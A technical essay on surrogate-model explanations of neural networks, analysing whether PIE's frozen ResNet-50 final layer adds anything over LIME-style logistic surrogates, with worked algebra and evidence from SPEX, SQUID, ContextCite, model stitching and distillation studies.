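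Another remedy is to let each feature's contribution be nonlinear. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026) introduced PL-LIME, which replaces each feature's straight line with a piecewise linear function anchored at the input being explained. On tabular data, PL-LIME had higher local fidelity than LIME and gave more stable explanations. It wouldn't help with image masks, because each mask entry has only two values and a straight line already fits any two points. On masks, a linear surrogate lacks only the interactions between entries.

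### Adding interactions

The clearest measurements of what interactions add come from language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the praise into criticism, and this effect depends on "fails" being visible. A method that scores words separately gives both a positive score, whereas SPEX reports them as a pair.

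SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of products of +1s and −1s, like the bicycle formula above, and assumes that only a few of the products matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, so that each large interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. Kang and colleagues compared it with LIME and other methods on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, giving each method a fixed number of masks. They measured fidelity as R-squared on 10,000 random test masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX's fidelity was up to 20% higher than that of methods without interactions, and LIME was one of the best of those methods. For the film reviews the output was a logit, so a softmax cannot explain the linear surrogates' lower fidelity there.

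They also ran SPEX on a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, divided into a 6 by 8 grid. The dog and the ball together contributed more to the model's description of the scene than the sum of their separate contributions. Different parts of the dog were partly redundant, like the segments of the Eskimo dog.

SPEX needs about 31,000 outputs for an input with 100 parts at the setting used in the main experiments. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions usually come with large effects from smaller subsets of the same parts. Boosted decision trees suit this structure because they build interactions up one part at a time. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the outputs for masked inputs, then extracts the most important interactions from the trees.

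Butler and colleagues varied the number of training masks and measured R-squared on 1,000 further masks per input. One of their four datasets pairs photographs with captions, and each input has between 60 and 85 image patches and words. The linear surrogate improved at first and then levelled off, while ProxySPEX, which models interactions, kept improving and was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average across the datasets. This is better evidence for Sun and colleagues' premise than a single low score, because if extra masks no longer help a linear model but still help one with interactions, the linear form must be limiting its accuracy.

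In the same experiments, more expressive surrogates were not always more accurate. With few masks, SPEX often did no better than the linear model. On the film reviews, random forests and small neural networks did much worse than boosted trees, although all three can represent interactions. A linear surrogate may therefore be more accurate than PIE when the training set is small enough.

### Why keep the surrogate linear

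LIME's surrogate is weak by design, because a person has to be able to read it. Garreau and von Luxburg write that "the goal of TabularLIME is not to produce a very accurate model", and they treat the surrogate's error as a hint about how far to trust the explanation.

More expressive surrogates are harder to understand. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its fidelity on the film reviews and captioned photographs, while LIME's usual display highlights five segments. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than separate scores, and Gaudel and colleagues have similar doubts about adding quadratic terms to LIME. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering a question. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations were flat lists, so they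 don't show whether people think in terms of SPEX's combinations.

This defence is weaker for PIE, because nobody reads a PIE surrogate, so making it more expressive doesn't make the explanation harder to read. But the gain may be small, because the Shapley values that EAC computes from the surrogate reduce all the interactions to one number per concept. In the wheel example, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for "bicycle" and 0 and 0 for "unicycle", the same as the linear coefficients. A perfect surrogate would therefore have produced the same explanation as the linear one, even for "unicycle", where the linear surrogate has an R-squared of zero.

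With more concepts, the linear coefficients and the Shapley values can differ enough to rank the concepts differently. Suppose a network's probability of "bicycle" is 0.9 if all five parts of the bicycle are visible and 0 otherwise, and showing the road always adds 0.1. With equally weighted masks, the linear coefficients are about 0.06 for each part and 0.1 for the road, so the road ranks first. The Shapley values are 0.18 for each part and 0.1 for the road, so the road ranks last.

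Even this error can be corrected without a more expressive surrogate. The same linear regression would return the exact Shapley values if it used Lundberg and Lee's weights instead of equal ones. Their method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values this way from a sample of masks. Butler and colleagues report that a linear surrogate with SHAP's scores as its coefficients can have an R-squared below zero on random masks. A linear model can therefore predict the network's outputs worse than a constant would, even when its coefficients are the Shapley values that EAC sets out to estimate.

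## What the retained layer adds to the functions a surrogate can represent

A surrogate can match the target model only if some setting of its parameters gives the right outputs. If PIE's front end is linear, keeping ResNet-50's final layer adds nothing to the functions PIE can represent. An ordinary logistic regression on the mask, which uses no part of the network, can represent the same functions. The softmax does let PIE represent some functions that LIME's linear model cannot.

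### Two linear steps make one

Sun and colleagues do not work out which functions their surrogate can represent, but the algebra is short. A linear front end computes $h(\mathbf{b}) = A\mathbf{b} + a$, where the matrix *A* has 2,048 rows and one column per concept, and *a* is the constant column. If *c* stands for the final layer's bias, the surrogate's logits are

$$W(A\mathbf{b} + a) + c = (WA)\mathbf{b} + (Wa + c)$$

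The product *WA* has 1,000 rows and one column per concept, and *Wa* + *c* is a list of 1,000 constants, so each class's logit is a constant plus a fixed amount for every visible concept. Multinomial logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one of several classes, applies a softmax to logits of the same form, $M\mathbf{b} + m$, where every entry of *M* and *m* is free. Every PIE surrogate with a linear front end is therefore a multinomial logistic regression on the mask.

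The reverse is true if the front end can reproduce any *M* and *m*, which means solving *WA* = *M* and *Wa* = *m* − *c*. Solutions always exist if *W* has full row rank, meaning that none of its 1,000 rows is a weighted sum of the others. One solution is

$$A = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}M, \qquad a = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}(m - c)$$

PIE and multinomial logistic regression then represent exactly the same functions.

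The particular numbers in the frozen final layer don't matter, because the front end can compensate for them. Suppose the layer has two classes and three features, with the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). To make a bicycle's front wheel add 20 to the first logit and nothing to the second, the front end can use the column (20, 0, 0). If the rows were (4, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) instead, the column (5, 0, 0) would have the same effect.

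ResNet-50's final layer has more columns than rows, so it can have full row rank, and a random matrix of that shape almost certainly would. The trained weight matrix might not. Sun and colleagues do not report its rank, but the weights are public, so anyone can compute it.

The front end doesn't need to be able to add the same number to all 1,000 logits, because doing so leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a trained network it may well be unable to, since the cross-entropy gradients for the 1,000 rows of *W* always sum to zero, and weight decay, a routine part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, pulls the sum of the rows towards zero. If the computed rank were 999 rather than 1,000 for this reason, the equivalence would still hold.

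The constant column matters more. Without it, the surrogate's logits for a fully hidden photograph would have to equal *c*, whatever the target model's output for that photograph. The frozen layer would then only restrict what the surrogate can represent.

With 30 concepts and a constant column, PIE has 63,488 trainable parameters, while multinomial logistic regression has 31,000. The extra parameters do not make PIE more flexible, because many different front ends produce identical logits.

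The same algebra applies to the version of PIE that Sun and colleagues trained without the network's final-layer weights. A random final layer almost certainly has full row rank, so the surrogate can represent the same functions as it can with the network's own layer, and training the random layer would not add any. If the two versions differ in accuracy, the difference must come from training. The same would be true of their "standard linear surrogate" if it ended in a softmax over all the classes. The network's own layer might still help training find good parameters from few masks.

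### What the softmax adds

LIME's surrogate makes a probability linear in the mask. PIE with a linear front end instead makes the log-odds between any two classes linear in the mask, and the softmax makes the probabilities nonlinear. A linear function can fit probabilities poorly. For the bicycle photograph, with equal weights on the four masks, the best linear fit had an R-squared of 2/3 for "bicycle" (both wheels visible) and zero for "unicycle" (exactly one visible).

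Two classes are enough for "bicycle". The alternative has a logit of 0, and "bicycle" has a logit of $-30 + 20b_1 + 20b_2$. For "unicycle", we add a third class, say "street", which the network predicts when neither wheel is visible. The logits are then 0 for "unicycle", $20(b_1 + b_2 - 1.5)$ for "bicycle" and $20(0.5 - b_1 - b_2)$ for "street".

| Mask (front wheel, back wheel) | Two classes: logit of "bicycle" | Probability of "bicycle" | Three classes: logits of "unicycle", "bicycle", "street" | Probability of "unicycle" |
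|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −30 | below 0.00001 | 0, −30, 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1, 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0, −10, −10 | 0.99991 |
| 0, 1 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0, −10, −10 | 0.99991 |
| 1, 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0, 10, −30 | 0.00005 |

Both fits are almost exact. The third class is essential for "unicycle". If the only choices were "unicycle" and "not unicycle", the log-odds *L* between them would be linear in the mask and would have to satisfy

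$$L(1,1) + L(0,0) = L(1,0) + L(0,1)$$

The two terms on the left should be negative and the two on the right positive, so the two sides cannot be equal. Cross-entropy training on the four masks would assign each a probability of 0.5, the same useless constant as the linear fit. With three classes, "unicycle" can score higher than "street" when one wheel appears and lower than "bicycle" when the second does, and neither comparison needs an interaction.

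The equation holds for the log-odds between any two of ResNet-50's 1,000 classes and for any two concepts, as long as the other concepts stay fixed. A rival class helps only where the target model assigns it some probability, because PIE's loss compares all the classes. If the network predicted "bicycle" both when an image showed two wheels and when it showed none, no linear front end could reproduce that behavior.

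In the beagle example, the softmax accounts for almost all of the interaction between the head and the body, but not for their interaction with the grass. With the grass hidden, revealing the head raises the network's probability by 0.30 if the body is hidden and by 0.50 if it is visible. In log-odds, the two increases are almost equal, at 2.5 and 2.4. Revealing the grass adds 1.4 to the log-odds if the head and body are both visible, and nothing otherwise.

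A logistic regression trained with cross-entropy on the eight masks, equally weighted, has an intercept of −3.70 and coefficients of 2.86 for the head, 1.74 for the body and 0.42 for the grass. Without using any layer of the network, it has an average squared error of 0.0025 and an R-squared of 0.97, compared with 0.009 and 0.89 for the linear surrogate.

LIME could use logistic regression too, since Ribeiro and colleagues' definition allows any family of readable models. This would keep the surrogate's outputs between zero and one. When Burger explained a random forest's predictions on census data using LIME's sampling, about 18% of the linear surrogates' outputs on new inputs fell outside that range.

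A logistic surrogate can still fit badly. Burger also trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and fitted logistic surrogates to its class decisions around 50 points on the boundary. Burger's skill score, which works like R-squared, averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the points being explained.

### Shapley values of the surrogates

The Shapley values of a linear surrogate are its coefficients, and PIE with a linear front end has the same property on the logit scale. If $A_i$ is concept *i*'s column in the front end, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the final layer's rows for classes *j* and *k*, the concept's Shapley value for the log-odds of *j* against *k* is

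$$\phi_i = (w_j - w_k) \cdot A_i$$

This takes one multiplication and no sampling. The log-odds are safer to use than a single logit, because the front end could add the same amount to every logit without changing any probability, so training does not determine the individual logits.

Statisticians have found the same property in simpler classifiers. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) studies weighted naive Bayes, which adds up one log-odds contribution per variable. With two classes, these contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value on the log-odds scale, but also depends on the other features on the probability scale.

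EAC therefore needs Monte Carlo sampling only because it explains a probability rather than the log-odds. In the logistic surrogate for the beagle, the dog's head always adds 2.86 to the log-odds, but the amount it adds to the probability depends on when it is included. It adds 0.28 if included first, 0.61 if included last, and 0.46 on average over all orders.

With only two classes, the sampling would not affect the ranking of the concepts. If the head has a larger coefficient than the body, adding the head to any set that contains neither raises the probability more than adding the body would, so the head's Shapley value must also be higher. With more classes, the rankings by coefficient and by Shapley value can differ, because different sets of visible concepts can make different classes the main competitors.

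Better fidelity also does not guarantee better Shapley values. The logistic surrogate's squared error is less than a third of the linear surrogate's, but to two decimals both give 0.46 for the head, 0.26 for the body and 0.06 for the grass. The network's own values are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.08.

If both surrogates train on every possible mask with equal weight, the best fit of each exactly matches the network's average probability over the masks that show a given concept, and over the masks that hide it. The difference between those averages is the concept's average effect when every set of other concepts is equally likely, so this effect is the same for the network and both surrogates. This holds for PIE with a linear front end if *W* meets the rank condition and training reaches the optimum. Sun and colleagues do not specify their sampling scheme. If it draws every set with equal probability,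 a fully trained PIE surrogate would give the same scores as a plain linear regression.

True Shapley values give every set size equal weight, and PIE can estimate them better than a linear surrogate can. For example, a probability might be 1 when all five parts of a bicycle are visible and 0 otherwise. A logit of 20 times the number of visible parts, minus 90, reproduces this probability almost exactly. The Shapley values computed from that surrogate are the correct 0.2 for each part, while the linear surrogate gives each part 0.06.

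### Changing the output scale in practice

Genomics offers a measured example of what a curved output can add. Deep networks there predict, from a DNA sequence, properties such as how accessible that stretch of DNA is to proteins. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced SQUID, a surrogate method for these networks. In most of their experiments, they made 100,000 copies of one sequence, gave each DNA letter a 10% chance of mutating and ran the network on every copy. They then fitted

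$$\phi = \theta_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \theta_{l:c}\, x_{l:c}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(\phi)$$

Here $x_{l:c}$ is 1 if position *l* holds the letter *c*, and φ is the sum of one contribution from each position. The curve *g* turns that sum into the predicted output. The softmax in PIE has a similar role, but its shape is fixed, whereas SQUID fits *g* as a combination of 50 S-shaped functions.

For one representative sequence, this surrogate's predictions on test copies had a squared correlation (R-squared) of 0.862 with the network's output. Ridge regression without the curve, which Seitz and colleagues treat as a version of LIME, scored 0.584. The curve also improved the fit across 50 sequences. It helped because the network's output levels off. Almost any two mutations in a seven-letter site where the protein AP-1 binds brought the output close to its background level, so further mutations had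 little effect, whereas a plain sum keeps subtracting for each one.

The curve may not account for all of the improvement, because the two surrogates also model noise differently. In SQUID's public code, switching off the curve forces the spread of the noise to be constant.

Seitz and colleagues then added a term for every pair of letters. The pairwise surrogates fitted better than the additive ones whether or not they included the curve, so interactions were still needed after a change of scale. But the curve changed which interactions appeared. At a location with three AP-1 sites, the pairwise surrogate without a curve showed positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites. With the curve, some interactions were positive and others negative, because the pairwise terms were no longer compensating for the missing curve. If researchers measure interactions between image segments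 on probabilities, some of those interactions may likewise come from the softmax.

The curve also improved agreement with laboratory measurements of single-letter mutations at 15 disease-related sites. The average correlation rose from 0.449 to 0.480 for Enformer, one of three networks tested, and by slightly more for the other two. These figures are weaker evidence about fidelity, since a surrogate can match laboratory measurements better than the network does. SQUID also needed 100 times as many network outputs as LIME's default image code. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, note that the computation required limits SQUID to selected locations in the genome.

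In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used a fixed change of scale for language models. To find which sentences of a supplied text had led a model to its response, they removed random sets of sentences and recorded the probability *p* that the model would still generate the original response. They then fitted a linear model to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because log-odds are not confined between zero and one as probabilities are. They used the lasso to keep few sentences in the fitted model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adopted the same transformation and calls the result "a more natural target" for a linear model.

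In one example, 32 masks were enough for an accurate fit on a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects. In tests on question answering and summarisation, the method with 32 masks matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not run the same regression on untransformed probabilities, so their results do not show how much the logit scale helped.

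ContextCite's surrogate is also narrower than PIE's. It has only two classes, the response and everything else, so it cannot represent "exactly one of these two sentences is present". It also minimises squared error in the log-odds, and the resulting fit can be very inaccurate when sentences repeat each other, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues list as a likely failure case.

Suppose five sentences each contain the answer, and the log-odds of the response are 10 if at least one remains and −10 if none does. With all masks weighted equally, the least-squares linear fit to the log-odds is 6.25 plus 1.25 for each remaining sentence. When all five are missing, this fit predicts a probability of 0.998, but the true probability is 0.00005. Log-odds of −10 plus 20 for each remaining sentence would get every probability almost exactly right. That solution has a large squared error because its log-odds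 are 90 instead of 10 when all five sentences are present. The difference hardly changes the cross-entropy, which PIE uses, because both values give a probability of almost 1.

### When keeping part of the network does matter

A nonlinear front end can represent interactions in the log-odds. One ReLU is enough for the two-class version of "unicycle", with a logit of

$$-10 + 20(b_1 + b_2) - 40\max(0,\; b_1 + b_2 - 1)$$

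This is 10 if exactly one wheel is visible and −10 otherwise. The frozen layer still adds nothing if the front end follows Zaval and Ozer's design, which puts an activation function between two linear layers. The second linear layer feeds directly into *W*, so the two again combine into a single linear layer. If *W* has full row rank, the surrogate can represent exactly the same functions as a small network with the same hidden layer and a freely trained output layer.

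If the front end instead ended in a ReLU, its output could not contain negative numbers, and the logits it could reach would depend on the numbers in *W*. ResNet-50's own feature vector also contains no negative numbers.

Keeping several layers can let a surrogate represent more functions even with a linear front end, because the retained part then contains nonlinear steps. Suppose a network's last layers compute the log-odds of "unicycle" from two internal features, *u* and *v*, as max(0, *u*) − 2 max(0, *v*) − 10. A linear front end can supply $u = 20(b_1 + b_2)$ and $v = 20(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$, which again gives 10 for exactly one visible wheel and −10 otherwise. This now depends on the retained weights, because if the network multiplied the second term by zero instead of −2, no linear front end could produce that pattern.

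Retaining the final layer alone also limits the functions a surrogate can represent when that layer has many more classes than features. ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, has 512 numbers in its feature vector for the same 1,000 classes, so the rank of *W* is at most 512. A PIE surrogate with a linear front end can then represent only some of the functions that multinomial logistic regression can.

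That restriction can reduce how many numbers the surrogate has to fit. For example, a network's feature vector could be a single number, *f*, and its final layer could give "unicycle", "bicycle" and "street" the logits 0, *f* − 10 and −*f* − 10. To reproduce the three-class table above, PIE would only have to learn $f = 20(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$, which has three numbers to fit, while a free logistic regression would have nine. But if the frozen layer were unsuitable, such as one that gave both "bicycle" and "street" the logit *f* − 10, the surrogate would always give those two classes equal probabilities.

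Language models are the extreme case, because their classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the ContextCite experiments, has 128,256 possible tokens and a feature vector of 4,096 numbers. For 30 concepts, a linear front end with a constant column would have about 127,000 numbers to fit, while a free logistic regression would have nearly 4 million. The frozen layer rules out most combinations of logits, but the language model can't produce any of those either.

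## Imitating outputs and retaining a layer

With a linear front end, PIE can represent only what a logistic regression on the mask can, even though it keeps ResNet-50's final layer. Any advantage must therefore come from its training data or the way it learns. PIE's front end learns from inputs and outputs, as LIME does, so Sun and colleagues' second premise does not distinguish the two methods. The frozen layer affects how PIE trains but does not change its training data.

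### What each method needs from the network

LIME needs only the target model's outputs, whereas PIE also needs the matrix and bias of the network's final layer. EAC's pipeline can handle many image classifiers, and Sun and colleagues call it model-agnostic, but it is not model-agnostic in LIME's sense because a random forest has no final layer to copy.

PIE uses more information from each pass through the network than LIME usually does, because it trains on all 1,000 probabilities. A surrogate without access to the weights could also record them all.

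The matrix *W* gives PIE extra information about the target model. Training on more than a million photographs shaped its rows, and the rows for two breeds of dog probably point in more similar directions than the rows for a dog and a fire engine. Masked copies of a single photograph would reveal little about these relationships between classes.

### Outputs do not fix the features

Sun and colleagues intend the front end to recover features "with the same semantics" as the target model's, but even a perfect match of the outputs cannot guarantee that it does.

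The softmax depends only on differences between logits. A thousand classes have 999 independent differences, for example each class's logit minus the first class's. Each difference is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in the feature vector, plus a constant. Matching the probabilities for one mask thus gives 999 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns, which leaves at least 1,049 directions undetermined. A change *d* to the feature vector has no effect on the probabilities if

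$$Wd = t\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some number *t*, where **1** is a list of 1,000 ones. Either *W* sends *d* to zero (*t* = 0), or it raises every logit by the same amount.

A layer with three features and two classes illustrates both cases. Its matrix *W* has the row (1, 0, 2) for "beagle" and the row (0, 1, 1) for "other", and there is no bias. Suppose that in the target model the three features respond to floppy ears, grass and brown fur.

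| Feature vector (ears, grass, fur) | Logits | Probability of "beagle" |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 (target model) | 5, 2 | 0.95 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 5, 2 | 0.95 |
| −1, −1, 3 | 5, 2 | 0.95 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0.95 |

A front end could produce any of these vectors. The target model responds mainly to the ears, but the third vector has a negative value for ears and a large one for fur. ResNet-50 could never produce that vector, because its feature extractor ends with a ReLU and an average, so its features are never negative. A linear front end can produce negative values. Ruling them out would not be enough, because the second vector has none.

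More masks do not help, because each one adds another unknown feature vector. For 30 concepts and a constant column, at least 32,519 of the front end's 63,488 degrees of freedom have no effect on any probability. Plain gradient descent never changes them from their random initial values, because its corrections to the feature vector have the form $W^{\top}(p'-p)$, which has no component in the undetermined directions. Adam can change them because it rescales the correction for each parameter separately, but the training data does not determine what they should be.

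The surrogate's probabilities, which are all that EAC uses, could still be right despite this, but there is one less reason to expect them to be. Sun and colleagues' third premise would be stronger if the front end gave the final layer the kind of input it was trained on, but PIE's loss does not measure whether it does.

Networks with more classes than features are different. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) reviews a theorem for this case. If two models give identical probabilities on every input, and their features and final-layer rows are varied enough, their feature vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. If the models also share a final layer, as PIE and its target do, their feature vectors must be equal. GPT-2 can satisfy the theorem's condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far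 fewer features, but ResNet-50 cannot because it has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features.

Even then, closely matching the outputs doesn't guarantee similar features. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and still have features that no linear transformation relates. PIE's cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant. Their proof doesn't apply directly to PIE, because it reorders the rows of the final layer, which PIE freezes. But it relies on a weakness that PIE's loss shares, which is that classes with tiny probabilities barely affect the loss. If the target model gives a class a probability of 0.0001 and the surrogate gives it 0.00001, the log-odds are wrong by 2.3, yet the loss rises by only about 0.00014. Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are improbable for any one photograph,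 so in practice the outputs determine far fewer than 999 directions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that training on differences between logits preserved a teacher network's features better than training on the KL divergence.

A network that learns only from another network's outputs can still develop features more like that network's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared image networks trained to imitate another network's outputs with networks trained on ordinary labels. The imitators' features were more similar to the original's, especially when there was little training data, but in language models they were often less similar. The image networks were deep and took photographs as input, while PIE's front end receives only a list of zeros and ones, so this is weak evidence that PIE recovers the target model's features.

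### Stitching unrelated networks together

PIE has the same form as model stitching, a method researchers use to compare neural networks. They join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, freeze both parts and train a simple connection between them, usually a linear map plus a constant. In PIE, the mask takes the place of the first network's output, and the front end is the connection. Some researchers had taken a stitched network's good accuracy as evidence that the two networks represent similar information.

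Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks that shared little or no relevant information. They trained one network on plain coloured images and connected it to the late layers of another trained to recognise greyscale digits. The stitched network sorted the coloured images perfectly, although none of them contained a digit.

Smith and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50 include connections placed directly before the frozen final layer, where PIE attaches its front end. In one test, they replaced the first network with random vectors clustered by class, and the final layer of an ImageNet model classified every test vector correctly. The same model's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%. In another test, they connected an ImageNet network to the final layer of a network trained on birdsong. The combination classified photographs from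 ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task.

They attribute these successes mainly to clustering. If the inputs for each class already form a tight group, a linear map can move each group to a place where the final layer gives the desired answer. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random vectors. Some stitches also failed. A network trained on images without informative texture reached only 49.2% when connected to the final layer of the ordinary ImageNet model.

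PIE has a harder task than these stitched networks, because it has to match 1,000 probabilities instead of picking one label. Still, a trained connection can evidently make a frozen layer give correct answers with inputs very unlike those it was trained on. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found that such connections tend to produce features outside the range that the receiving layers normally encounter. They also tested, on networks trained on small photographs, whether stitching measures each layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network, as it should. This held for 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer when they trained the connection on the task, and for every layer when they fitted the connection to the receiving network's own features.

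Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call fitting to the features "direct matching" and fitting to another model's probabilities "soft label matching". PIE uses soft label matching, which they think may be too lenient as a test of similarity because a connection can get the right output by exploiting quirks of the later layers. They think direct matching may be too strict because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. For ResNet-50's final layer, those are the 1,049 or more undetermined directions.

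### Fitting the feature vectors instead

PIE's front end could learn from the target model's feature vectors. Running the network on a masked photograph produces the feature vector anyway, and a user who has the final layer's weights will usually have the rest of the network too. With $v(\mathbf{b})$ for the target model's feature vector under mask **b**, the front end would minimise

$$\sum_{\mathbf{b}} \bigl\| A\mathbf{b} + a - v(\mathbf{b}) \bigr\|^2$$

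This would determine all 2,048 directions, given enough varied masks, but a linear front end would still approximate the network no better than a method that sees only outputs. Least-squares coefficients are weighted sums of the values being fitted, so multiplying the fitted feature vectors by *W* and adding the bias gives the same logits as an ordinary linear regression of each logit on the mask. Regressing the logarithms of the ratios of the network's probabilities on the mask gives the same log-odds, so the frozen layer and the feature vectors would add nothing to what the probabilities provide.

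This equivalence does not apply to a nonlinear front end, but research on knowledge distillation offers some evidence about that case. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In *Knowledge Distillation with the Reused Teacher Classifier*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2022) gave the student the teacher's frozen final layer and trained the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's feature vectors. They also tried matching the logits after the frozen layer. The table shows results for one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

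| Training method | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 73.09% |
| Ordinary distillation, with the student's own final layer | 74.42% |
| Teacher's final layer, matching logits | 77.09% |
| Teacher's final layer, matching feature vectors and logits | 77.88% |
| Teacher's final layer, matching feature vectors | 78.08% |
| Teacher | 79.42% |

Matching feature vectors worked best, perhaps because of how the choice of loss affects the gradient. If *v* and *v′* are the teacher's and student's feature vectors, the gradient with respect to *v′* is $2(v'-v)$ when the loss compares features and $2W^{\top}W(v'-v)$ when it compares logits. Multiplying by $W^{\top}W$ removes any error in the directions that *W* sends to zero and changes the relative size of errors in other directions.

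The third row is the closest to PIE, because the student keeps the teacher's final layer but learns only from that layer's output. Its 2.7-point lead over ordinary distillation is the best evidence in these experiments that retaining a layer helps. However, the lead may not come entirely from the retained layer, because the students with the teacher's layer also had an extra block of three convolutional layers, with about 17% as many parameters as the student, and minimised squared differences between logits instead of comparing probabilities. The additional parameters probably don't explain the whole gain, because feature matching still reached 76.73% with a block only 2% as large as the student.

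Chen and colleagues also tried training a new final layer from scratch. Accuracy stayed near 52% at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5, although the new layer could in principle have learned the teacher's weights. Reusing more of the teacher's late layers raised the student's accuracy from 78.08% to 78.47% and then 78.88%, but eliminated most of the saving in size.

These figures measure accuracy on the true labels, but a surrogate must also reproduce the target model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues' student networks were deep and processed whole photographs, so they could match the teacher's features much more closely than a linear function of 30 binary inputs can.

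Language models show a similar advantage for feature matching, but the reason is less clear. In *OPRD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to match a teacher's internal features on text the student had written. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the best student trained on output probabilities, and training was 1.44 times as fast. They argue that the final layer discards information the student could use. This argument fits ResNet-50 better than it fits language models. The Qwen3 models in *OPRD* have about 151,000 possible tokens and only 2,048 or 2,560 features, so an exact match of the outputs would normally determine the last feature vector, though not the features in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues also argue that feature matching avoids the random error from comparing the probability of only one sampled token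 at each training step. This explanation doesn't apply to PIE, which compares all 1,000 probabilities.

### How the frozen layer changes training

The retained layer can still affect which surrogate the training finds. For one mask, a step of gradient descent with step size η changes a linear front end's matrix by $-\eta W^{\top}(p'-p)\mathbf{b}^{\top}$. The surrogate's logits depend on *M* = *WA*, so the step changes *M* by

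$$\Delta M = -\eta\, WW^{\top}(p'-p)\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}$$

A logistic regression with free coefficients would change *M* by $-\eta(p'-p)\mathbf{b}^{\top}$. The difference is the factor $WW^{\top}$, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of the dot products between every pair of rows in *W*. Because of this factor, an error on one class also changes the logits of classes with similar rows.

Suppose the rows for "beagle" and "basset hound" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and the row for "fire engine" has length 1 and is at right angles to both. The surrogate initially gives each class a probability of one-third. The last two columns show how much one step of size 1 changes each class's coefficient for a visible concept.

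| Class | Target model's probability | Surrogate's probability | Change, free logistic regression | Change, PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Basset hound | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Fire engine | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

The free regression slightly lowers the coefficient for "basset hound", because the surrogate gave that class a little too much probability. PIE raises both that coefficient and the one for "beagle". Raising both is useful if the visible concept, such as a floppy ear, favours both breeds on other masks, but harmful if the concept is what distinguishes them, because later steps then have to reverse the increase.

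If PIE's front end is linear, this effect disappears with enough training. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose PIE and the free regression start with the same constant logits and zero contribution from every concept. In both, each step changes *M* only by adding multiples of the training masks. Among the matrices these steps can reach, only one set of log-odds minimizes the loss. If *W* meets the rank condition, plain gradient descent therefore leads both surrogates to the same probabilities, even on masks outside the training set and however few masks they trained on.

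The frozen layer can thus improve a linear PIE's predictions only if something breaks this equivalence, such as stopping training early or using weight decay to keep the front end's weights small. Either is plausible. Zaval and Ozer stopped after 50 passes, and the logits of improbable classes change very slowly because their gradients are tiny. With few masks and short training, the similarities between classes recorded in *W* might compensate for missing data. A test of this hypothesis has to allow for differences in training speed, because the factor $WW^{\top}$ also changes the size of the steps, so a learning rate that suits one surrogate can be poor for the other.

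A randomly initialised final layer would provide no such guidance. With 2,048 features, the cosine similarity between two random rows typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, and which classes are linked is unrelated to their meaning. The version of PIE without parameter sharing may have had such a layer.

### When training fails to find the match

For nonlinear surrogates, the outcome of training can depend heavily on the initial weights. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible. On handwritten digits, a small student chose the same top label as its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a larger student, ResNet-56, agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80%, even with 50,000 additional synthetic training images.

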